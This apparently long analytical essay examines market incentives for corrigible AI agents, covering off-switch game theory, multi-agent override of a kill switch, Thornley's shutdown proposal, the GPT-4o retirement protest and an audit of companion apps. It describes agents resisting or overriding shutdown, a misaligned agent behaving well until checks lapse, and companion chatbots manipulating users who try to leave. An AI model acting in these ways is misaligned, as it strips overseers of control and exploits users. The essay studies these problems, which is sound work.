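In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) looks at sellers and business customers instead. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot saves money, but now and then it does something harmful, like giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

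The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add more safety training before it competes for travellers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency but suits its needs better.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win business from the others. Part of its gain is their loss, so the industry gains less than the agency does. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data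 as would be best for industry profit. This is about 3% less than would be best for "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from the services to profits. If the services are more alike, at 0.8, the agencies aim for about 9% more than would be best for market welfare.

This supports the idea that business customers will pay for well-behaved AI. It doesn't show that they pay for too much safety, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. Competition can also reduce safety, since it lowers each agency's profits and so gives the agency less to gain from preventing accidents.

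The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, because one improvement to its model can make every agency safer but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The agencies would sometimes be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but they don't because each bargains separately. The provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text the model processes, because a subscription lets it keep more of the benefit.

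For corrigibility, the provider's incentive may matter more than the agencies'. A business that deploys an agent can add approval prompts and limit which accounts the agent uses, but the provider does most of the training that could make a model accept or resist shutdown. Tsoy's result suggests that the provider could spend too little on the model's underlying dispositions even if customers demand good behaviour.

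Tsoy assumes that the firms using the AI pay for its accidents, which drives their spending. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. This last assumption is a fair simplification for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. It fits approval prompts less well, because customers dislike the interruptions that make them safe.

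### When approval mostly protects other people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task and its user spends 20 seconds approving each one. Approval then takes about 67 minutes per task, or $67 of the user's time at $60 an hour. Without approval, one task in a thousand includes a bad action that causes a $200,000 loss. Approval catches half of these actions, so it reduces the expected loss per task from $200 to $100. The user bears only half of any loss, and other people bear the rest.

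| Per task | Society | User |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $100 | $50 |
| Time spent approving | $67 | $67 |
| Net benefit of approval | $33 | −$17 |

Approval is worth having for society, but the user turns it off despite being careful and well informed. They would keep it on if they bore at least two-thirds of the loss.

Experience is also likely to make them underestimate the danger. There is a 61% chance that a run of 500 tasks will include no bad action, so many users will conclude that they are wasting an hour on each run. Even a user who bore the entire loss would stop approving if they thought the chance of a bad action was below about one in 1,500. The example also optimistically assumes that people read the two-hundredth prompt as carefully as the first.

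Cheaper approval would change the user's decision. If the AI asked about only the 20 riskiest actions, approval would take less than seven minutes and cost about $7. The benefit to the user would exceed that cost if those 20 prompts caught just 14% as many bad actions as all 200 do.

### Liability and insurance

If the law made this user pay for the whole loss, approval would save them $100 and they would leave it on. If the law made the provider pay the other half, the user would still save only $50, but the provider would also save $50. The provider could then offer a discount of between $17 and $50 a task for leaving approval on, and both would be better off. It could also redesign the prompts to take less time.

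Liability is a weaker deterrent when the person responsible cannot pay. A user with only $20,000 can't lose $200,000, so requiring approval saves them only about $10 a task, and they turn the requirement off even if a court could order them to pay the full amount. The same applies to a company that would be liable for more than everything it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest harms, which are the ones that concern people worried about loss of control.

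It can also be hard to establish who is responsible. One company may train the model, another may build the agent and a third may deploy it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, and argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows about the others' part. Tsoy's main model exempts the provider from liability because the provider doesn't fully control how its customers train and deploy the AI model. An extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with loyalty and with harm to third parties, but computer scientists have given both much less thought.

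Insurance can strengthen or remove these incentives. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a flat premium, the user no longer saves even $50 by approving actions. If the insurer knows whether approval is on, it can charge $100 less per task when approval is on, and a user who pays the full premium will choose approval. Insurers would need to observe how people run their agents and have enough data on past losses to set a price. This will probably be easier for mistaken purchases than for agents that resist shutdown, because insurers have little data on such resistance.

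Fines work much like liability in Tsoy's model. They make accidents more expensive, so companies invest more in preventing them. A minimum safety standard also increases investment if it is above the level the market reaches by itself. A subsidy can increase investment without cutting profits, but the government has to fund it. If standards are too strict, firms could decide not to use the AI model, or the provider could leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout, so real rules would probably achieve less.

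### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some oversight a legal requirement, whatever buyers want. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there or people there use the output.

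None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety rules. Companies are therefore selling agents well over a year before the Act's stop-button requirement takes effect.

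Many agents may never fall under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because the classification depends largely on what they are for. An agent that decides university admissions would probably qualify, while one that sells its owner's car probably wouldn't, even though it can read email and spend money. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to identify and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Most risk management elsewhere is also voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

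Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's oversight rules suit agents badly, because EU lawmakers wrote them before agents were widely used and because people buy agents to work largely on their own. An employer could appoint a well-trained overseer, provide a working stop button, and still give that person more actions to watch than anyone could follow.

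## The argument that an autonomous agent can still be easy to stop

People who think companies can sell agents that are both autonomous and easy to stop rely on the fact that an overseer can press a stop button without being able to follow everything an agent does. An owner can leave an agent alone for hours to sell a car, then change their mind and expect it to drop the sale at once. The agent doesn't need to be able to resist its owner to work without them.

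### Buyers want results

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) describes demand for agents as "derived demand", meaning that people want an agent only for what it gets them. Few people, for example, would have software compile price lists for gas grills just to watch it work. They use an agent because it decides better than they would, or because it saves them a lot of effort while deciding about as well or even somewhat worse. An agent can also keep trying after repeated failures more easily than a person can, but its owner has no use for that persistence once they stop wanting the result.

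Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers to want AI agents, like human ones, to be capable, to know the consumer's preferences and to act on them faithfully. An estate agent who kept marketing a house after the owner had withdrawn it would be unfaithful, however good they were at selling. Agents must also learn when to act alone and when to defer. This should be easier for an agent selling a house than for one buying a house, because sellers mostly care about price and speed, while buyers may care about schools, commuting time and dozens of other things.

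This is a forecast from economic theory, and Shahidi and colleagues say it is less clear what people will pay for these qualities. Derived demand suggests that buyers don't want an agent that resists them, but not that they will pay to prevent that resistance. Someone who accepts slightly worse decisions to save effort may turn off approval prompts for the same reason.

### The off-switch game

An agent can have its own reason not to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

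Suppose an agent is about to accept an offer for its owner's car. It estimates a 90% chance that the sale is worth 10 points to the owner and a 10% chance that it is worth −50, perhaps because the owner has promised the car to a relative.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Accepts the offer at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Waits for an owner who catches every bad case | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
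| Waits for an owner who catches a fifth of bad cases | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 | 5 |

If the human judges perfectly, waiting for their decision is worth 5 points more to the agent than acting. The agent gains from a working off switch because the human presses it only when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or harmful. The benefit comes from the human's judgement, so if lightning pressed the switch at random, the agent would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

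Careless approval removes most of this benefit. If the owner catches only a fifth of the bad cases, waiting is worth 1 point more than acting, so asking is worthwhile only if it takes less than a point's worth of the owner's time. If this owner also mistakenly blocks more than one good action in nine, waiting is worth less than the 4 points from acting, and an agent that cares only about what is good for the owner will bypass the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

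The original analysis of human error assumed that the agent's belief followed a bell curve and that people made mistakes in one particular pattern. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues criticised these assumptions as unrealistic and extended the analysis to any belief and any degree of human error. The problem with careless judges therefore doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumption.

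An agent's confidence matters as well. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for the bell-shaped case. If the agent expects an action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, it waits for the human only when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where a higher β means that the human makes more mistakes. With σ and β both at 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If its uncertainty halves, that range shrinks to between −0.125 and 0.125. This is awkward for anyone hoping to sell both qualities. Buyers want an agent that knows their preferences well, but the better it knows them, the less reason it has to wait for an owner who makes mistakes.

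### The Oversight Game

An agent that works overnight may make hundreds of decisions, so its owner can't judge each one. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks the human, while the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model work in which forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

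They prove that under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from asking less cannot harm the human by doing so. The game must be a "Markov potential game", in which whenever one side alone changes its behaviour, a single shared score changes by exactly as much as that side's own payoff. The human must also get no private benefit, beyond the shared score, from being asked.

Suppose the agent stops asking at one step and gains 3 points. The shared score must also rise by 3. If the human also saves time that is privately worth 1 point to them, they gain 4 points in total. But if the question was privately worth 5 points to them, perhaps because they learned something from it, they lose 2 points overall and the guarantee no longer applies.

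The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, which makes the result true almost by definition. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for designers to meet. An agent rewarded only for finishing errands wouldn't meet them if its owner also cared about privacy.

Weaker guarantees hold when the rewards differ slightly, but they become loose over long tasks because small differences can add up for a patient agent. If each side's reward includes a private part of up to 0.1 points per step, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.99, the human could in the worst case lose 4 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 40 points when the agent gives itself more autonomy.

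Overman and Bayati tested their approach on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. They trained one language model to play the agent and another to play the human, and gave both the same reward, which penalised harm and unnecessary interruptions. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

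In a simpler test, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava, which it had not encountered in training. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the agent's goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Violations still fell from about 15% to zero, and the human intervened at about 28% of steps. An overseer may therefore be useful even if they are much worse at the task than the agent.

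These results are encouraging evidence of what agents can learn with the right rewards. They are weaker evidence of how owners would behave, because a language model played the human, and real people can get bored of reading prompts. The researchers also built the risks into the scenarios and designed the rewards to favour asking at those points.

### Training agents not to care when they stop

Both games depend on an agent that roughly shares its owner's interests. Thornley, whose theorems link an agent's patience to tampering with its shutdown button, proposes a safeguard meant to work even if developers give an agent the wrong goals. He would train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer earning $10 to earning $5 in a two-day run, but would have no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run.

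Having no preference between two options is different from thinking them equally good. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had thought pistachio and plain mint equally good, they would now prefer the mint with chips to the pistachio. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between runs of different lengths, so that no improvement to a longer run makes them prefer it to a shorter one.

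Developers would train this by giving an agent less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. They would also prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy would be to choose lengths at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents, which are much less capable than the agents companies now sell.

In practice, an agent can usually change only the odds of being shut down. Suppose it earns $5 a day and its owner will probably switch it off after the first day. It can spend $1 to make a shutdown less likely.

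| | Total if stopped after day 1 | Total if still running on day 2 | Chance of reaching day 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | $5 | $10 | 10% | $5.50 |
| Resist | $4 | $9 | 90% | $8.50 |

An agent that maximised its expected total would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown is $1 better if the run ends after one day and $1 better if it lasts for two, so the agent allows it. This also assumes that the agent won't pay to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, which Thornley thinks will be true of competent agents.

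Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die. Such a person would still make long-term investments but wouldn't spend anything on living longer. An agent like this could still be patient in the way its buyers want, for example by holding out for a better offer on a car.

Buyers would have to accept an agent that doesn't try to stay in operation for their benefit. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of surviving to make another $100 if it works honestly, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3. The agent steals anyway, because $2 is better than $1 if somebody shuts it down and $102 is better than $101 if nobody does.

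Thornley replies that the owner can shut the agent down and retrain it to count stealing as a loss. This is a good answer to the worry about losing control, but a weaker one for a customer whose agent has already stolen something. A company that depends on an agent for its income might also dislike that the agent wouldn't spend even a cent to prevent an accidental shutdown. The agent could still protect itself from damage, such as being hit by a car, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal.

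The proposal prevents resistance only when the agent would have to give something up to resist, so an agent might still block its shutdown button by accident. It might also commit in advance to resisting shutdown if it later receives good news, provided it would give up little enough by doing so. Thornley expects such cases to be rare or easy to spot. He may be right, but that is harder to test on simple agents than whether they choose between run lengths at random.

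### Letting agents earn autonomy

An owner can decide how much to trust an agent after seeing how it performs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which proposes "graduated autonomy". Under this approach, people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. If the agent proves reliable, they relax the approval requirements, so that further autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Somebody selling a car through an agent might approve every message in the first week and only price offers in the second, but always approve the final transfer.

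The companion report treats the ability to stop an agent as a separate principle. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that are outside the agent's reasoning and that it can't tamper with. An agent with a good record gets fewer approval prompts, but its owner keeps the same power to stop it. This is probably the most practical argument for selling agents that are both autonomous and easy to stop.

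People can also stop an agent gradually. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and activates a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Both make stopping less drastic for a business than switching everything off at once.

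How quickly an agent can earn trust depends on how rare the feared failure is. If failures are independent and future tasks resemble past ones, about 300 tasks in a row without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. A busy agent could complete that many routine purchases, but a good record at shopping is weak evidence that it would stop when told to. Developers would have to test that separately, and again after a major update to the model.

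The companion report's controls are for agents that malfunction or that people misuse or compromise. The report explicitly excludes agents that work as their developers built them to but pursue misaligned goals. Such an agent could even benefit from graduated autonomy by behaving well until people stopped checking. The separate stop control would then matter most, and the agent would have the strongest reason to look for a way around it.

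### Whether oversight removes the benefit

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can make agents expensive to use and undermine their "core value proposition" of working autonomously. In the car example, if each question takes 2 points' worth of the owner's attention, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 7 points and waiting for the careless judge is worth 3. Acting without asking is worth 4, so asking is better only with the perfect judge.

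According to Bengio and colleagues, Perplexity and Anthropic both told the US government that users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving actions without scrutiny. Overseers may also lose the skill to spot mistakes. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. That saves time and might keep reviewers more attentive, but it relies on the system to recognise those actions.

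The objection that oversight takes too much time applies much less to off switches, but Gardhouse and colleagues have doubts about those too. Somebody has to specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Reversing the agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one.

A stop button pressed by the owner avoids the problem of specifying triggers, but it works only if the owner notices that something is wrong. It also can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email. A stop button therefore can't replace all approval, though sellers may be able to require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse. That would suit an agent selling a car better than one that emails strangers all day.

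### When several agents share an overseer

Even if each agent willingly defers to its owner, several together may not. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a marketing manager who oversees two agents, each controlling one of a firm's two advertising campaigns. Each agent can launch its campaign and override the manager's kill switch, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign.

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 by itself and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. If one agent has scrapped its campaign, the other prefers to wait, because it expects waiting to be worth 0.49 and launching to be worth 0.48. Each agent is therefore corrigible by itself.

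If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to the first and 60% to the second, and the result is the weighted average of their values. The table shows what each agent expects when neither scraps its campaign, with agent 1's expectation first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

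Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, since it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 still prefers to launch, since it expects −0.10 if it does and −0.18 if it waits. Both agents therefore override the manager, and both expect a worse result than if both had waited. Each launches to avoid the risk that the manager will run only the other campaign.

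If the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, the agents remain corrigible together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of individually corrigible agents. But a small interaction between the campaigns can change the result. With σ and β at 1, the threshold for acting without waiting is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait. If the other agent's action raises that value by 0.15, the total is 0.55 and the agent acts without waiting.

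The advertising example is quite easy to fix. Overriding the manager never raises an agent's expected value by more than 0.08 over waiting, so a penalty of 0.1 for overriding would make waiting the best choice whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting, or designing their work so that its combined effect is roughly the sum of the separate effects. Their model assumes that the agents can't communicate. Two agents that shared what they knew about the campaigns might disagree less, though they might also mislead each other.

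A more general reply is that the agents in this model can override the kill switch, while the Singapore report recommends controls that agents cannot reach. If the manager's switch worked whatever the agents preferred, neither agent could launch a campaign against the manager's wishes. This is a good reason for companies to build stop controls outside the agent instead of relying only on its willingness to defer. One firm can do this more easily than a market of separately owned agents can. When one person's agent sells a car to another person's agent, each owner can stop only their own agent, and Agrawal and colleagues expect arrangements with several overseers to be harder still.

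## Attachment to AI companions and opposition to retiring models

A stop control outside an agent's reach is useless if nobody is willing to use it. The arguments so far mostly assume that people want to be able to stop an AI system, and are about whether the system would let them. Some ChatGPT users, however, organised under the hashtag #Keep4o to oppose the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A model retirement is a provider's withdrawal of an AI model from its users. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o whenever it liked, and these users think it should not have been free to do so.

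### What the users wanted

Many users who opposed retiring a model wanted to keep the same companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user whose assistant was named Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The user could still talk to ChatGPT, but considered Rui to be GPT-4o itself and the new model to be someone else.

Others objected that OpenAI had not consulted them. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Paying customers complained that they had bought a choice of models and then lost it. This last complaint doesn't depend on attachment to GPT-4o, and customers could make it about a feature removed from a spreadsheet program.

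Some users depended on GPT-4o for practical reasons. One described it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the model a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people. It cites the campaign's own survey of 604 people, in which 47% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid reported that their therapists viewed this positively. The survey probably attracted the people the model had helped most, so its results are weak evidence about the typical user. But a disabled person who loses an aid that works has a reasonable complaint even if few others share it.

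A few posts treat the model as having interests of its own. The title of Lai's paper comes from a user begging OpenAI not to "kill" the model. But the press release argues almost entirely from users' interests, and even complains that an OpenAI employee showed more sympathy for a newer model than for a customer.

The arguments from continuity and dependence support long notice, a way to export a companion's history, and perhaps a period of paid access to the old model, but not an obligation to run it forever. The argument from the model's own interests would justify more if it were sound, but a model's warmth is poor evidence that it has interests, because a system trained on human writing can seem attached to life whether or not it has anything to lose. Retirement, unlike death, can also be reversed if the provider keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

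The campaign also demanded that OpenAI publish the text-only weights of GPT-4o and the related model GPT-4.1. This would have satisfied the users who wanted continuity, but nobody can recall a published model from every computer that holds a copy. That loss of control might be acceptable for a chatbot from 2024. But if providers routinely published the models people love, they could not withdraw them for any reason, even if they later discovered a danger.

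### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Petitions and testimonials appeared within hours. Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Altman also said that OpenAI would watch its usage in deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

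In late September, after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but users who had fought to keep GPT-4o for such conversations saw it as a second removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now had the qualities users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

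The campaign called the 0.1% figure misleading because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. This is a fair objection. If one user in twenty could choose the model, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could. Even 2% is a small minority, but the figure leaves out people who had given up on GPT-4o because the system kept switching them to other models.

Most people lost access to GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it, but software developers and others with some technical skill could still use an older version through the API, the service that lets other programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI removed the latest version from the API on 17 February, while a version from November 2024 was still available when Wu wrote in August 2026. Some users had already begun to build their own substitutes through the API.

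### Who protested, and about what

Lai studied the first protest, using 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and found relational attachment, such as treating the model as a friend, in 27% and practical dependence in 13%. About 6% expressed both. Another 59% of posts fit none of the researchers' categories, so most posts expressed neither grief nor disrupted work that the researchers could identify.

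The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post about a loss in public may feel it more strongly than others or describe it more dramatically. Lai's percentages therefore describe a campaign during its first week and don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o.

Lai also asked what turned private complaints into demands for rights. Of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of posts with milder or no complaints about lost choice. Language about friendship and loss showed no such pattern. The 52% figure comes from 31 posts, and Lai calls the result suggestive. The campaign's press release nevertheless presents it as proof that the uprising was mathematically predictable.

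Wu's much larger study, published in August 2026, covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The posts date from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, a period that includes the final retirement. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its treatment, and a post could be counted in two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
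| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public values and ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

Attachment is the most common reason for opposing retirement, but only by a small margin. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, while in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Some of the anger was therefore about how the company behaved, and better notice and franker explanations might have reduced it even if OpenAI had retired the model on the same date.

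About 12% of the posts that made demands fell under Wu's category "rights and welfare", which combines the moral status of AI with the rights of users and respect for relationships between people and AI. The share that demanded protection for the model itself must therefore be smaller, by an unknown amount.

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts by reason and by demand. To check the sorting by reason, Wu compared how five AI models and one human researcher sorted 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement on the main categories. Wu had not yet checked the sorting by demand, so those percentages are less reliable.

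Only 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai offers an explanation based on earlier research into the closure of Soulmate, a companion app (a product sold as a friend, partner or confidant played by an AI). Some Soulmate users thought of their companion as a personality they could carry with them, and rebuilt it on another service. Others thought it existed only inside the app, and mourned it. Many #Keep4o users likewise thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so moving elsewhere made no sense to them and they pressed OpenAI to reverse its decision. Not everyone with a companion on a general-purpose chatbot sees it as tied to one model. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which combines interviews, a survey and Reddit posts, describes how people create, maintain and recover companions when the product changes.

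### What the protest won

The campaign delayed GPT-4o's final retirement until 190 days after its first removal, and paying users could select the model for all but a few of those days. In its retirement notice, OpenAI also said these users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the model is.

Daily posts peaked around the February retirement, but the campaign did not change the date or secure permanent access to the model. In August, OpenAI had removed almost everyone's default model overnight. By February, most people had moved on, and the remaining users mattered much less commercially. This suggests that attachment delays a retirement while the attached customers are numerous or profitable, and that a provider can wait until they aren't. But this is only one case, and OpenAI has not published how it weighed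 the decision.

The warmer successors probably made it easier to retire GPT-4o, because some users will have found an acceptable replacement. But users may also become attached to a model designed to be as likeable as its predecessor, and OpenAI will presumably want to retire that model too.

OpenAI did not present the retirement as an emergency, so GPT-4o is a poor test of whether attachment would delay a shutdown needed for safety. But the company did have a safety concern about the model. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu also records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. So when OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, it gave some of the most attached users a model it thought more likely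 to encourage unhealthy reliance. This is a modest example of customers getting a company to reverse a change that had a safety benefit. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have restored the model if GPT-4o had been helping people build weapons.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

OpenAI had to deal with users' existing attachment to GPT-4o when it introduced successor models. Some companion apps appear to exploit such attachment, or at least users' good manners, when users try to leave.

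In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people judged the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the rate for all six was 31%.

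PolyBuzz sent manipulative replies to 59% of farewells and Talkie to 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, pressing for an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. The replies came after a very short conversation, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

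The audit can't establish that any company designed these replies. A model could learn to cling to users from fiction, or from training on what users reward, without anyone at the company asking for it. Flourish produced none of these replies, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without them. The companies mostly earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they have little financial reason to look hard for the problem.

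To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then click a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

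| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

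The main result, up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye, appears to come from the number of messages. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after the neutral reply and 3.60 after the hint. The time they stayed averaged 16 seconds after the neutral reply and 98 seconds after the hint, which is about six times as long but still less than two minutes.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The more forceful replies made people angry, and some stayed just long enough to tell Jessie off. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. When Jessie told one person that they could not go, the person offered to come back after eight in the evening.

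These results complicate the argument that buyers will punish an AI that ignores their wishes. People said they would punish neediness and coercion, but the most effective tactic had no measurable effect on their intention to leave the app, probably because it didn't feel like a tactic. A developer who removed only the replies that customers complained about would leave in place the one that kept them in the app longest.

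Attachment may have contributed little to this effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The study shows that a well-chosen sentence can delay someone who has no bond with a chatbot, but not how much longer it would keep someone who has had a companion for two years. That person might find it harder to leave, or might have seen the same line too often to respond to it.

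The figures also apply only to people who say goodbye, since someone who just closes the app never sees the reply. In three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, though the share rose above half in the longest ones.

### People who left a robot switched on

Closing a chat doesn't switch anything off, so experiments in which people decide whether to turn off a robot come closer to the shutdown problem. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They worked with the robot to plan a week and played a question-and-answer game with it, while a hidden experimenter controlled it throughout.

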